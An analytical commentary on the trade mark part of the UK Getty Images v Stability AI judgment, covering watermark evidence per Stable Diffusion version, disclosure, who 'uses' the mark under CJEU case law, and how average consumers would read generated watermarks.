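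How much can a test with no watermarks rule out? The judgment contains no calculation of this, but a simple one is possible. If each picture has a chance *p* of having a watermark, the chance that *n* independent pictures all lack one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Statisticians commonly take 3/*n* as the highest rate that an empty sample still allows. For 4,000 pictures it is

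*p* ≈ 3/4,000 = 0.00075, or 0.075%

At that rate, a million pictures would include about 750 with watermarks. The Everypixel article put the output of Stability's official channels at two million pictures a day, which would mean about 1,500 with watermarks. If 1% of the users were in the UK, they would see about 15 of those a day. The true rate may have been far lower, or zero, but the test could not rule out numbers like these.

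Even 0.075% is too low a limit, because the 4,000 pictures were not independent. Stability made them by running each of 1,000 prompts four times. The chance of a watermark depends heavily on the prompt, so if the first picture from a prompt has no watermark, the other three are less likely to have one. Those three therefore add less information than pictures from three new prompts would. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never produces a watermark, the test amounts to only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The right limit lies between 0.075% and 0.3%.

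Stability had conceded that v1.x produced a non-trivial number of watermarks, yet v1.4 produced none in 4,000 test requests. The same test therefore cannot show that another version is free of them.

Brox said that the DiffusionDB test was a not very precise attempt to estimate probability, and that a million samples would have been better. Both experts thought that the archive might contain too many prompts from artists, and Brox agreed that the test probably understated how common watermarks were. The judge gave the test very little weight. Stability had not explained how it checked whether any of the 1,000 prompts was a Getty caption, so she declined to find that none was.

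### The findings for each version

| Version | Getty Images watermark shown to a UK user | iStock watermark shown to a UK user | Routes that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 and v1.3 | Yes | Yes | Developer Platform |
| v1.4 | Yes | Yes | Developer Platform and DreamStudio |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | Yes | No | Download, Developer Platform and DreamStudio |
| SD XL and v1.6 | No | No | None |

Getty's experiments did not include v1.1, and the judge made no specific finding about it, although her conclusions refer to v1.x as a whole.

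For v2.x, the judge relied on the pictures found online, the users' comments, the "news photo" tests and Stability's concession. None of the pictures Getty had tied to a version came from v2.0. But v2.1 was developed from v2.0, the prompt "news photo" had produced watermarks on both, and DreamStudio's support team had acknowledged the watermark problem in February 2023, when the site was running v1.x and v2.0. There was no comparable evidence for iStock watermarks. No user had reported one from v2.x, and the prompt "vector art" no longer produced one.

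The legal news service Law360 reported in *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) that there was no evidence of a single user in the UK generating Getty Images or iStock watermarks. The judge said this only about SD XL and v1.6, so the report made the outcome sound worse for Getty than it was. If there had been no such evidence for any version, the whole trade mark claim would have failed at this point.

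Getty asked her to infer that the two later versions had the same fault as their predecessors. She refused, partly because Stability had worked on removing watermarks from the training data before it released SD XL. The experts did not think any filter was perfect, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary, and the pictures of Donald Glover and the Gabba seemed to confirm this. But nobody knew how many watermarked pictures remained in the data, or whether there were enough to affect the results of ordinary prompts.

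The judge was more impressed by the lack of complaints about the later models. Reddit users had posted watermarks from v1.x within days of its release, and from v2.1 within weeks. For SD XL and v1.6 she had no confirmed example, although Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter. Getty also had 700,000 customers and 145 million visitors to its websites each quarter, any of whom might have reported one. One Reddit post from October 2023, after the release of SD XL, showed a very distorted Getty Images watermark, but the user did not name the version, and older ones were still in use.

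Getty explained this silence by arguing that generated pictures cost almost nothing to make, so a user who gets an unwanted watermark will delete the picture and try again. Users might also think that watermarks were normal for the model. Getty compared this with trade mark cases about confusion, where claimants often struggle to find customers who were misled and the courts do not insist on them. The judge agreed that most users would discard the picture, but rejected the comparison. A judge may use her own opinion to decide whether people are likely to be confused, but she needed evidence to find as a fact that someone in Britain had been shown a watermark. For these versions, she had "not one jot of evidence" of it.

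The judge's reasoning is persuasive if SD XL produced watermarks about as often as v2.1 had, because someone would probably have posted one, but less persuasive if watermarks had become very rare. The threshold was a single picture, and with millions of pictures a day, even a tiny rate would eventually show a British user a watermark. The same large numbers had helped Getty with the earlier versions, but the judge knew that real prompts had produced watermarks with those versions. For SD XL and v1.6, the rate with ordinary prompts could have been zero.

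The caption evidence leaves a similar gap. By the rule of three, finding no long captions among 10,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to about three in 10,000. DreamStudio's users had made at least 243 million pictures by June 2024. At the site's default of four pictures per prompt, that is roughly 61 million prompts, and up to about 18,000 of them could have been copied captions. Some of those users might have received a watermark, as Getty did with the Gabba. But that possibility does not prove on the balance of probabilities that any did, and Getty had chosen not to argue from statistics.

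### The DreamStudio pictures that nobody examined

Getty could have looked for the missing evidence in Stability's own records. Before an English trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, a process called disclosure. One agreed topic was when Stable Diffusion produced watermarks. On 5 June 2024 Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, wrote that the company held more than 243 million pictures generated by DreamStudio users. The firm said that copying them from cloud storage would take 472 hours and that storing them would be "incredibly expensive". It called disclosure on this scale disproportionate and noted that Getty had not said how it would analyse the pictures. Getty's solicitors, Fieldfisher, replied on 25 June that Getty would not ask for them.

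At trial, Getty said that it would have handled disclosure differently if Stability had openly denied that users were shown watermarks. The judge did not believe this. Stability had always maintained that Getty's experimental pictures were contrived, and Getty knew that it had to prove its case. Getty had also stressed how important the lawsuit was to its business and to the public. It had chosen not to pursue disclosure of other pictures, apparently because of the cost, so it could not complain that they might have changed the outcome.

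Getty has some grounds for complaint. Stability discouraged it from examining the pictures, then won on the later versions because Getty had no examples. Stability also held the records and could have searched them itself if it was confident that they contained no watermarks. But Stability did not have the burden of proof, and the judge observed that Getty could have taken a sample of the 243 million pictures.

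A sample would not have had to be very large. If SD XL put a watermark on one picture in 100,000, a random sample of 300,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, by the rule of three. At the speed Bird & Bird quoted, copying that many would take about 35 minutes. One person checking a picture every second could finish in 83 hours. Getty would have needed to know which version had made each picture. It might not have needed to know where the user was, since the judge accepted examples from abroad as evidence of what happened in Britain. Getty would have risked finding no watermarks, which would have given Stability much better evidence than its 4,000 test pictures.

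The lack of a sample also mattered for the versions on which Getty succeeded. A count of the DreamStudio pictures could have shown how often v1.4 and v2.0 produced watermarks. For v1.x, Getty also chose not to survey the complete DiffusionDB archive, which contained another 14 million real users' pictures and was free to download. The judge could therefore find that British users had been shown watermarks, but not whether there had been a handful or many thousands.

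## Whether Stability or the user uses the mark

The user types the prompt that produces a picture with a Getty watermark, but Stability's model generates the watermark. Trade mark law makes a defendant directly liable only for its own use of a sign, so the High Court had to decide whether Stability or the user had used the mark. Stability argued that the user had. If the judge had agreed, Getty would have lost on every version of the model, however many watermarks British users had seen.

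### What counts as use

Section 10(4) of the Trade Marks Act gives examples of using a sign, including putting it on goods, offering goods for sale under it, supplying services under it and displaying it in advertisements. The list is open-ended and gives little help when several parties contribute to the same act, as when a shop prints a customer's design on a T-shirt.

For such cases the judge applied a test developed by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A defendant uses a sign only if it does so in its "own commercial communication", meaning in its own dealings with customers. This requires "active behaviour and direct or indirect control of the act constituting the use". The CJEU explained in *Coty v Amazon* (2020) that the test requires control because a trade mark entitles its owner to forbid a use, and only someone who controls the use can stop it. A company that merely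 creates the technical conditions for others to use a sign does not use the sign itself, even if those others pay it for the service.

The use must also take place in the course of trade, which means in commercial activity for economic advantage and not as a private matter. Finally, it must relate to goods or services, which depends mainly on what users take a watermark to mean.

### The European cases

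Much of the argument concerned four CJEU cases in which a trade mark had appeared without permission but the court held that the defendant was not the one using it.

The best-known case is the CJEU's *Google France & Google* (2010), about AdWords, the service through which Google sells advertisements next to its search results. Advertisers choose keywords, write the advertisements and pay Google for each click. In 2003, Louis Vuitton discovered that searches for its trade marks brought up advertisements for websites selling imitations. Google also offered advertisers keywords that combined the marks with words such as "imitation" and "copy". The CJEU held that an advertiser uses a mark by choosing it as a keyword. It held that Google, though acting in the course of trade, did not use the mark by storing the keyword and displaying the advertisement, because the commercial message was the advertiser's.

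The CJEU reached a similar result in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), holding that when sellers list goods under a trade mark on an online marketplace, they use the mark and the marketplace does not.

In *Daimler* (2016), the defendant was a garage that had once had permission to call itself an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer in online advertising. When the arrangement ended, it tried to have these descriptions removed, but some stayed online. The CJEU held that an advertiser is not liable for a website that ignores its instructions, or for other businesses that repeat the advertisement on their own initiative.

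In *Coty*, Amazon had stored bottles of Davidoff Hot Water perfume for an independent seller who had no right to sell them in the European Union. The CJEU held that storing goods is a use of the mark only if the company storing them itself aims to offer them for sale or put them on the market. Only the seller had that aim, so Amazon's storage of the perfume was not a use of the mark.

The CJEU did not treat Google, eBay or Amazon as the user of the mark, although each had earned money from services that others used to sell disputed goods. Stability argued that it should be treated the same way. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that followed the trial, reported before the judgment that Stability denied any control over the production of watermarked pictures. *Daimler* was another parallel, because the defendant in that case had not wanted the disputed use of the mark and Stability did not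 want the watermarks. Getty replied that these were exceptional cases with very specific facts.

### The evidence on control

Stability's counsel, Cuddigan, argued in closing that the user was completely in control of the model. When the judge questioned this, Cuddigan accepted that it was an overstatement and that control was a "nuanced" issue.

He had put a milder version to Farid, Getty's technical expert, in cross-examination. He suggested that the model was a tool and that a more detailed prompt gave the user more control over it. Farid agreed only in part. He compared Stable Diffusion with Adobe Photoshop. Someone who paints in Photoshop places every pixel and so has complete control of the result. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion can make the prompt more specific, but eventually has to push a button and wait to see what comes out. The training data also limits the user. Farid said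 that if the model had been trained on no images of dogs, he could keep asking for a dog and never get one. The judge accepted this evidence.

Stability's own witnesses showed how much the company controlled on DreamStudio and the Developer Platform. Hodesdon, who worked on the servers that ran the model, explained that both services checked prompts and pictures. If a filter found harmful content in a picture, the server could send the user an error message instead. Another function looked for celebrities' names in prompts and changed the prompts where necessary to prevent realistic pictures of famous people. Auerhahn, the former Stability engineer, confirmed that users paid for access to both services.

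The judge attached most importance to the training data, from which the model had learned to draw the watermark. From v2.0 onwards, Stability had chosen that data and decided which filters to apply. Getty's counsel asked Brox, Stability's expert, whether the watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove Getty's pictures from the data, and he answered that this was his guess. Stability had also produced the weights for these versions and written the code that ran them. The judge considered that Stability had done much more than a company that stores perfume or lets advertisers choose keywords.

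Stability had also argued that nobody would want a picture with a watermark, because the watermark spoils it. The judge thought this made it very hard to argue that users controlled when one appeared, and concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control. Users could partly remedy the problem with a negative prompt. This had not fully worked for the Japanese temple garden, but a Reddit user reported that excluding "watermark" or "text" usually worked. Even when it works, users are unlikely to try it until they have seen a watermark.

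Stability's terms of use made users wholly responsible for their pictures, but the judge held that this could not change Stability's having some control over the pictures. Stability also pointed out that Getty had told the Court of Appeal, in an earlier dispute about the scope of its case, that users who prompt the model for images of child abuse commit the crime and Stability does not. Stability asked why the same rule should not apply when a harmless prompt produced a watermark. The judge answered that a watermark, unlike those images, can appear when the user has not tried to get it.

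The judge rejected Stability's suggestion, made in a footnote, that any use of the sign was a private use by the consumer, because it assumed that the consumer was in total control. She also rejected its argument that users saw the watermark only after they had signed up or downloaded the model, too late for it to influence their choice. She held that a sign can still indicate who is behind a product when customers see it after that point.

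The judge concluded that Stability put the watermarks on the pictures through its model and offered these pictures to consumers as part of its business. Section 10(4) lists both acts.

### Why Google escaped and Stability did not

Stability's power to prevent the watermarks can't fully explain the different results. Google could have refused to sell Louis Vuitton's name as a keyword, just as Stability could have removed more watermarked pictures from its data. Google also designed the system, ran it and charged for it.

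The source of the sign is a better explanation. Google's advertisers chose the keywords, eBay's sellers wrote the listings, and the perfume reached Amazon's warehouse with the name already on the bottles. In each case, another business had supplied the sign for its own trade. Stability's users typed prompts such as "photo of two girls hugging", which contained no sign, and the model added it to the image.

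In an earlier case, which the CJEU summarised in *Coty*, a drinks company called Frisdranken Industrie Winters filled cans for a customer. The cans already had signs on them that resembled someone else's trade marks. The CJEU held that the company was not using those signs, because it only carried out a technical step on the customer's instructions and had no interest in how the cans looked. Stability would have been in a similar position if its users had uploaded pictures with Getty's banner already on them. But the users neither supplied the banner nor asked for it, and Stability's model added it to the pictures it generated.

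Getty also had no other business to sue over these pictures. Louis Vuitton could pursue the advertisers, but a private user who deletes a picture spoiled by a watermark is not trading, so if Stability did not use the sign, nobody did. This does not prove that Stability was liable, since an unwanted sign can appear without anyone infringing the mark. But *Coty* leaves room for similar reasoning, because the CJEU said that Amazon might itself be using the mark on bottles whose seller it could not identify, if Amazon would then be the one putting them on the market.

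Control is the more debatable part of the finding. Neither Stability nor the user could tell in advance which picture would have a watermark. However, indirect control is enough under the test, and Stability could influence how often watermarks appeared, as it tried to do before it released SD XL.

### When the model runs on the user's own computer

The judge's reasoning is easiest to accept for DreamStudio, where Stability ran the model, checked the picture and sent it to a paying customer. When users download the model, they run it themselves. Stability does not see the prompt, cannot block the picture and does not charge for it. An expert user can also change the code or train the model further on new pictures.

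The judge accepted that Stability had less control over downloaded models, but still held it responsible for v2.x because it had trained the model, released the weights and written the code. People who download a model understand that they are running a tool on their own machine, but she did not think this gave them total control over the result.

The judge distinguished downloads from the other routes when she compared Stability's products with those in Getty's registrations. On DreamStudio and the Developer Platform, Stability supplied a service (generating pictures) and goods (the pictures themselves). With a download, its only service was releasing code and weights, which did not match the services for which Getty had registered its Marks. The pictures, however, counted as goods whichever route the user took.

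The judge's reasoning is weakest on this question. The judge identified the relevant act as affixing the sign to a picture. When a user has downloaded the model, that happens on the user's computer, perhaps months after Stability released the file. It is hard to see how Stability puts a picture on the market if the picture has never left the user's hard disk.

Suppose a company sells embroidery machines with a library of built-in patterns, and one pattern sometimes adds a famous logo to a customer's shirt. The company has caused the logo to appear, and the customer could not have expected it. The judge's points about training and control would apply to the company. But the logo would less obviously be part of the company's own commercial communication, because it sold only the machine.

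The CJEU's reason for requiring control also partly supports each side. Stability could have prevented the watermarks before it released the weights. Once a user had downloaded them, only the user could stop the model from producing more. There was less evidence of economic advantage from downloads, because Auerhahn's evidence about payment concerned DreamStudio and the Developer Platform. For the downloaded model, the judge had to rely on the more general point that Stability ran a business in the UK and provided Stable Diffusion as part of it.

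Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), a summary by an American law firm, describes the finding on use in terms of pictures shown through Stability's API and DreamStudio. The finding is most secure for those pictures, but the judgment also extends to downloads. This matters in practice because the clearest Getty Images watermark known to come from a real user, on one of the Japanese temple garden images, appears to have come from Hugging Face rather than a service Stability hosted.

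### The versions that CompVis released

Stability had to answer for downloads only from v2.0 onwards, because the judge held that CompVis had published the v1.x files.

Getty had some evidence against this besides the emails about "our" model. Stability admitted in its written defence that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. On 26 July, its chief executive, Mostaque, had told colleagues that the model would appear on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability. But Stability's page did not yet exist when v1.x came out. In its announcement of 10 August, Stability said that Esser and Rombach had led the work, and it linked to the pages of CompVis. On those pages, CompVis thanked Stability for a "generous compute donation", described the weights as research artefacts, and advised against using them in products without further safety measures.

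Two days before that announcement, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned the group about using one name for both the academic model and Stability's commercial service. If someone used the open model to generate "horrible things" that the service would have filtered out, he wrote, it might be hard to separate the two in public. He suggested releasing the academic model under another name. The judge took this as a sign that Passos regarded the academic model as CompVis's product.

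Getty also asked the judge to draw a conclusion from the absence of one witness, a Stability employee named Vencu. He had supplied computing services to the research teams since February 2022 and had taken part in some of the discussions. The judge agreed that he might have known something relevant, but refused to infer anything that would contradict the documents.

The judge held that Stability's help with the project did not make it directly liable, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024). Under that decision, a company does not itself infringe a trade mark by directing, commissioning or procuring someone else's infringement. The company may be jointly liable, but Getty had given up that argument. The CJEU had made a similar distinction in *Google France* and *Coty*, saying that a company that enables others to use a mark might be liable under other rules.

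The ruling removed the v1.x downloads from the claim. This also limited the iStock part of the case to watermarks produced through Stability's own services, because v1.x was the only version for which Getty had proved that British users were shown iStock watermarks.

| Version and route | Who trained the model | Who ran it | Stability's filters on prompts and pictures | Did Stability use the sign? |
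|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.x, downloaded | CompVis, on computers paid for by Stability | The user | No | No |
| v1.x, on Stability's services | CompVis, on computers paid for by Stability | Stability | Yes | Yes |
| v2.x, downloaded | Stability | The user | No | Yes |
| v2.x, on Stability's services | Stability | Stability | Yes | Yes |

Stability could therefore be liable for a watermark that v1.4 produced on DreamStudio, but not for an identical one that the same file produced on a home computer. The judge wrote that Stability had "absolute control and/or responsibility" over the training data. For v1.x, only "responsibility" can be right, because she had not found that Stability chose the data. She held that Stability took responsibility for the data by offering the model on its own services.

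It follows that either training a model or running it as a service may be enough to count as using the mark. If a model trained by others produced an unwanted trade mark, a company hosting it might not easily avoid liability by pointing out that it had no part in the training.

### Criticism of the finding

The fullest criticism of the finding on responsibility comes from Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, who calls it "complex and controversial" in *Trademark infringement and AI*. The judge relied on the facts that Stability had created the system, that the watermarks would not have appeared without it, and that Stability could have taken steps to prevent them. Sookman observes that the same is true of many operators of sophisticated online services. In other areas of law, including copyright and defamation, courts have treated these facts as relevant but not always sufficient.

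One reply is that the judge also relied on the fact that users neither wanted the watermark nor asked for it, which distinguishes Stability from a website that displays what its users have posted. Many of the laws that Sookman mentions also protect internet companies from liability for material supplied by others, and a company that supplies the material itself has less claim to that protection. In *Google France*, the CJEU treated the protection as a separate question from whether Google had used the mark.

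Sookman also notes that earlier cases did not involve systems that respond to prompts autonomously and unpredictably. People who use such systems have failed to obtain copyright or patents for the results because they contributed too little. This seems to help Getty more than Stability. If a prompt contributes too little to make the user a picture's author, it is odd to hold the user solely responsible for a watermark the prompt did not mention.

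In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida declined, at a preliminary stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That may seem inconsistent with calling a stray watermark a company's "commercial communication", but Sookman accepts that the free speech and trade mark tests are different. The trade mark test does not require anyone at Stability to have meant to say something, and a shirt given the wrong label by mistake can still infringe.

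*Trade mark liability in the age of generative AI* (2026), by the London law firm Lewis Silkin, objects that none of the acts listed in section 10(4) clearly applies to an AI output. The judge thought two of them did. Even if she was wrong, the list only gives examples, and the CJEU pointed out in *Google France* that the equivalent European list was drawn up before online commerce had fully emerged.

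The Court of Appeal's decision on Samsung smartwatches also supports her. The court held Samsung liable for watch faces that copied the trade marks of Swatch's brands and were available through Samsung's platform. According to Taylor Wessing, the court found that Samsung had used the marks even though the court could not necessarily say which type of use this was. Lewis Silkin attributes the result to Samsung's close involvement in marketing the watch faces. Lewis Silkin's earlier commentary, *A mark of progress* (2025), presents the Getty ruling as building on such cases.

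### When the user asks for the trade mark

The judgment gives much less guidance on users who want a trade mark in their picture. Getty had promised not to rely on prompts that contained its own Marks, so the judge did not have to rule on them. Taylor Wessing (2025) considers it unclear whether Stability would still be the one using the mark when the user wants it there. The firm adds that developers may be happy to filter out watermarks but will be less keen to filter out other brands.

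If a user asked for a runner in Nike shoes, Stability would still have trained the model and could still block the word "Nike". But the user would have supplied the sign, as Google's advertisers did, and would be pleased to see it in the picture. The judge accepted Farid's evidence that users control what they ask for. She also thought that whether people feel responsible for a picture may depend on whether they deliberately tried to get it. Both points would help Stability.

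Chatbots fall between these two cases. Someone who asks for advice on running shoes will probably receive a list of brands without having named any. The system supplies the names, as it did Getty's watermark, but they are useful to the person asking. Lewis Silkin doubts that this would usually infringe, even if the chatbot's owner uses the marks. Most shoe brands have not registered their marks for AI outputs, customers are unlikely to be confused, and the law allows honest references to other companies' products. The firm thinks this may change if brands start paying to appear in the answers.

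On 13 November 2025, nine days after the London judgment, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss trade mark claims by the *Toronto Star* and other publishers against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. As Sookman explains, the publishers allege that Cohere's model often invents the text when a user asks for a particular article and the model is not connected to outside sources, and that Cohere uses their trade marks in connection with this material. American trade mark law differs from English law, and the ruling means only that the claims can continue. But the alleged facts would test the limits of the judge's reasoning in *Getty*, because these users had asked for a publisher's genuine article.

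## What users take a watermark to mean

Besides proving that Stability had used the watermarks, Getty had to show that it used them "in relation to" goods or services. For this, the sign must give customers the impression of a trade link between the goods and the trade mark's owner. Stability said that users would see a watermark on a generated picture as a fault in the software. Getty said they would think that the picture came from Getty, or that Getty had some arrangement with Stability, such as a licence to train the model on Getty's photographs.

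People can see a trade mark without reading it as a message of this kind. In *Trebor Bassett v The FA* (1997), a company sold cards with photographs of England footballers, whose shirts showed the team's three lions logo. The court held that the company was not using the logo as a sign for the cards. Stability wanted the same result for the watermarks.

### The three kinds of user

The court had to consider what the watermarks would mean to the average consumer. In *Lidl v Tesco* (2024), the Court of Appeal explained that the average consumer represents a range of people whose opinions may differ. A court can therefore find confusion if a sign would confuse a significant proportion of them, even if many others would not be confused. This helped Getty because it did not have to show that most users would be confused.

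By the end of the trial, both sides accepted that there were at least three kinds of average consumer, one for each way of accessing the model. The High Court found that people who download the model are the most skilled. Some build it into other products, such as design tools. Users of the Developer Platform know less but can still program. DreamStudio users need no special technical knowledge.

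The judge found that a significant proportion of users in the first two groups would understand how the model was trained and why it produced watermarks, but that a significant proportion of DreamStudio users would not. Courts normally exclude people with specialised knowledge when defining the average consumer, but programmers are the ordinary customers for a model that takes programming skill to run.

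The parties also disagreed about how closely users look at their pictures. A careless user is more likely to miss a misspelt watermark, so Getty argued that the general public would pay little attention. Stability argued for "the highest degree of attention", because people use the model to make pictures from their own descriptions. The judge decided that all three groups of users would pay at least moderate attention, and that some users, such as those preparing a presentation for work, would pay close attention.

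Taylor Wessing advises brand owners that the average consumer may differ depending on how people access an AI model, and that this may affect whether there is infringement. In this case the judge reached the same overall conclusion for all three groups, but for partly different reasons.

### People who see someone else's picture

Getty wanted to add a fourth group, made up of people with little or no technical skill who see a watermarked picture because a friend or colleague shows it to them, or because someone else has installed the model for them. They would know less about the model than the other users and would not have read any of its documents. The Supreme Court had confirmed in *Iconix v Dream Pairs* (2025) that confusion can arise after a sale, for instance when people see an acquaintance wearing a product. But a court must consider "realistic and representative" encounters with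 the sign.

The judge did not think Getty's examples were realistic. Someone who needs help downloading the model would also struggle to run it, and Stability's counsel, Cuddigan, remarked that "[y]ou have DreamStudio for people like that". David Stanley, a Getty witness, said designers put watermarked previews into draft designs so they can find and license the pictures later. The judge replied that a designer who has generated a picture already knows where it came from and does not need the reminder.

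The judge accepted that people often share generated pictures, but expected them to choose ones that look good. The only known examples of users sharing watermarked pictures were posts that drew attention to the watermark, mostly on forums where other users understood the cause. Getty's argument was also hard to reconcile with its explanation that the lack of complaints was due to users throwing watermarked pictures away. Getty had not set out this scenario in its written case.

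This reasoning depends on the watermark being unwelcome. If the model adds a fashionable logo to a pair of shoes, users may be happy to share the picture, and a court might then have to consider how other people who see it understand the logo.

### What users would have read

Both sides agreed that the court must consider a sign in context, but Getty wanted to limit the context to what is on the screen when the picture appears. Stability wanted to include the model cards, licences and terms that users came across beforehand. These included terms that made users responsible for their pictures, and a model card's warning that generating true representations of people or events was "out of scope".

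In the leading case, *Specsavers v Asda* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that a court must consider all the circumstances likely to operate in the average consumer's mind. For example, someone who saw the disputed sign in an Asda store would already know whose store it was.

Some later judges were wary of letting defendants rely too heavily on context. In *PlanetArt v Photobox* (2020), the judge gave the example of a trader who sells counterfeits, who still infringes even if he tells buyers they are fake. Getty relied in particular on *Lifestyle Equities v Royal County of Berkshire* (2024), in which the Court of Appeal had some sympathy with this caution but left open how far context extends. Getty also cited *Shorts International v Google* (2024), about YouTube's short-video feed, in which the judge took account of the YouTube logo on the screen but not of the user having opened the feed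 through YouTube's app.

In *Getty*, the judge preferred Stability's approach. *Specsavers* set no time limit on the relevant circumstances. The result in *Shorts* made sense because some people would see the feed on another person's screen without having opened the app. In *Getty*, the judge had just rejected Getty's argument for a similar group, so every relevant user had gone through the steps needed to reach the model, and whatever they would remember from those steps could count as part of the relevant circumstances.

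She then considered which documents a reasonably careful user would have read.

| Route | Document | How users came across it | Would the average consumer have read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download (v2.x) | Model card and web pages | On the pages that offered the model | Yes |
| Download (v2.x) | Licence | Behind a link, with no request to read or accept it | A significant proportion would not |
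| Developer Platform | Terms of service | In a pop-up asking users to accept them | Yes, or at least skimmed them |
| Developer Platform | Licence | Through a link in the terms | A significant proportion would not |
| DreamStudio | Terms of service | Users had to accept them to continue | Yes, or at least skimmed them |
| DreamStudio | Licence | The terms told users that they "must review and follow" it | Yes, or at least skimmed it |

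Stability argued that people who download a model without reading the licence are not careful enough to be average consumers. It cited *Morley's v Nanthakumar* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal held that drunk customers of a chicken shop were not average consumers. The judge did not find the comparison useful. The licence was "extremely dense", and nothing on the download pages suggested that users had to read it. Experienced users would see no risk in skipping it.

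The least technical users are the ones who would have looked at the licence, because of an instruction in DreamStudio's terms. Stability won the argument about context, but this had little effect on the outcome. The judge thought that DreamStudio users would not remember the details or connect them with a watermark on a particular picture.

### Stability's four arguments

Stability gave four reasons why users would not take a watermark as a message about origin. The first was that users know they are responsible for the pictures their prompts produce. The judge agreed that users understand the effect of their prompts, but thought it very unlikely that they would feel solely responsible for a watermark they had not wanted or asked for. Stability replied that people who ask for a "news photo" know they are using the model for something outside its intended scope. The judge thought that only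 those who had read the model card would know this, and that even they would blame the model's training for the watermark.

This partly answers Stability's argument, but a user who does not feel responsible for a watermark may simply think the software has made a mistake.

Stability's next argument, about technical understanding, addressed that possibility. Several Reddit users had correctly explained the watermarks. One wrote that "if the model sees something enough it replicates it", and another suggested using AI to remove the watermarks from the dataset before the next training run. In December 2022, a Mastodon user wanted a drawing of the northern lights but kept getting night-time photographs with Getty watermarks. They guessed that the model "overfits a bit", meaning it had learned some of its training pictures too closely.

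The judge accepted that people with this knowledge would probably not think that Getty had supplied the picture. She held that they could still think Getty and Stability were connected in some way, because they could know that the model learned from Getty's photographs without knowing whether Getty had agreed to it.

Many DreamStudio users would not have this knowledge. The judge thought that a significant proportion would believe either that the picture came from Getty or that Getty was linked in some way to the service. She gave the example of a Reddit user who was surprised to get an accurate watermark and wondered whether the model could also produce other protected material by accident. This is good evidence that the user was puzzled, but not that the user believed Getty was involved. The picture also seems to have come from Playground, a platform unconnected with Stability. By contrast,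 the DreamStudio user who complained about Getty watermarks in February 2023 told the support team that he or she already understood the cause, as the judge accepted some users of the site would.

Stability also thought users would notice that the photographer's name under the Getty watermark was always an illegible smudge. But none of the Reddit users had mentioned it, and Stanley said Getty's customers were busy people who missed many things.

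Stability argued that people look for a company's name in certain places, which on a website are the web address, the page title and the logo at the top. DreamStudio had Stability's branding in all three. Stability also said that users would expect a clear announcement of any partnership with Getty, rather than a distorted watermark on a picture.

Stability's counsel showed Stanley a page of Getty's website with photographs from a technology exhibition, one of which included an Intel sign. Stanley agreed that nobody would take it for Intel's website. The judge thought the context was very different. The Intel sign was part of the photographed scene, like the three lions on the footballers' shirts, whereas the generated banner lay across the picture, where photo agencies normally put their watermarks. Newspaper readers know which newspaper they are reading and still understand a credit under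 a photograph as naming its source. In the same way, a DreamStudio user could know that Stability ran the site and still connect the picture with Getty.

Stability added that the pictures looked wrong. Thomas Barwick, a photographer who supplies Getty, said he had seen none that he would mistake for real images. Many pictures from Getty's experiments did look wrong, with extra limbs or distorted faces. But the judge did not think that ordinary users, who lack a professional's eye, would find the musician or the Japanese temple gardens obviously wrong. She accepted that the more distorted a picture or its watermark was, the more likely users were to realise that Getty had no connection with it. Her finding therefore applies only to reasonably clear watermarks.

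Stability's last argument was that evidence was lacking. No user had testified to being misled, and Stability said that if people thought a licence was involved, Getty's customer messages would be "riddled with queries". The judge replied that people who get an unwanted watermark will usually just make another picture. Getty's claim over SD XL and v1.6 had failed despite a similar explanation, but the question here was how users would perceive the watermark, which did not need the same proof.

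### The user who asked about a licence

Getty also had direct support from one message, written by the American user who had sent in a batch of pictures with iStock watermarks in October 2022. The user asked, "are these images legal to use in my projects?", and then asked how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty.

Getty answered that it had no affiliation with Stable Diffusion. The user replied, "I kind of assumed as much", but asked Getty to explain the pictures if there was no licence. Stability took this to mean the user had never believed in a connection. The judge disagreed because the user had been unsure enough to ask Getty whether the pictures were legal to use. She concluded that the message matched her own impression of how people would react.

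The user may have believed there was a licence, or may have suspected there was none and phrased a complaint as a question. Cross-examination could have settled this, but Getty did not call the user as a witness.

The judge also relied on a Reddit user who recognised the iStock watermark and was "not sure istock will approve those generated pictures". That doubt suggests that the user did not think iStock had already given permission. Before the judgment, Taylor Wessing had listed the weight of these few user comments among the questions for the judge. The judge gave them considerable weight, although they mostly show that users recognised the name and knew where the model had learned it.

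### Would users think that Getty had licensed the training?

The finding about technically skilled users depends largely on their belief that Getty had licensed its pictures for training. These users knew that a model had made the picture, so they were unlikely to think that Getty had supplied it. The judge held that a significant proportion would still think there was a connection, "including because" they would believe that Getty had granted such a licence. She added that DreamStudio users would not expect a major company to let others use its pictures and name without permission, so they would naturally assume that Getty had given permission.

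Stability objected that watermarks were rare. It argued that users would have generated many pictures without a watermark before they saw one, and that a watermark on a single picture would make no sense as a notice of a licence. The judge said she could not tell whether watermarks were rare and had no basis for assuming that users had already made many pictures. Stability also pointed out that people know watermarks are meant to stop them using a picture until they pay. The judge thought this made it more likely that users, especially on DreamStudio, would think Getty had rights in the generated picture.

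Users who understand where the watermark came from have good reason to infer that Stability trained on unlicensed previews. A company licensed to train on Getty's photographs would expect copies without the watermark, as any other licensed customer would, and a model trained only on those copies would not learn to reproduce it.

Some people did draw that conclusion. Whoever wrote the Hugging Face notification of September 2022 suspected "unauthorized scraping". A user who wrote to Getty the month before said AI companies were using pictures from across the internet without the owners' consent. On Reddit, someone joked about one day getting a picture of a raised middle finger, with a rude message to the people who had used it for training.

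The judge found that people who downloaded v2.x would have read the model card, which said that Stability had trained the model on part of LAION-5B. Anyone familiar with that dataset would know that it was a list of pictures found on the web, not a licensed archive. The judge did not discuss this when she considered what these users would believe about a licence.

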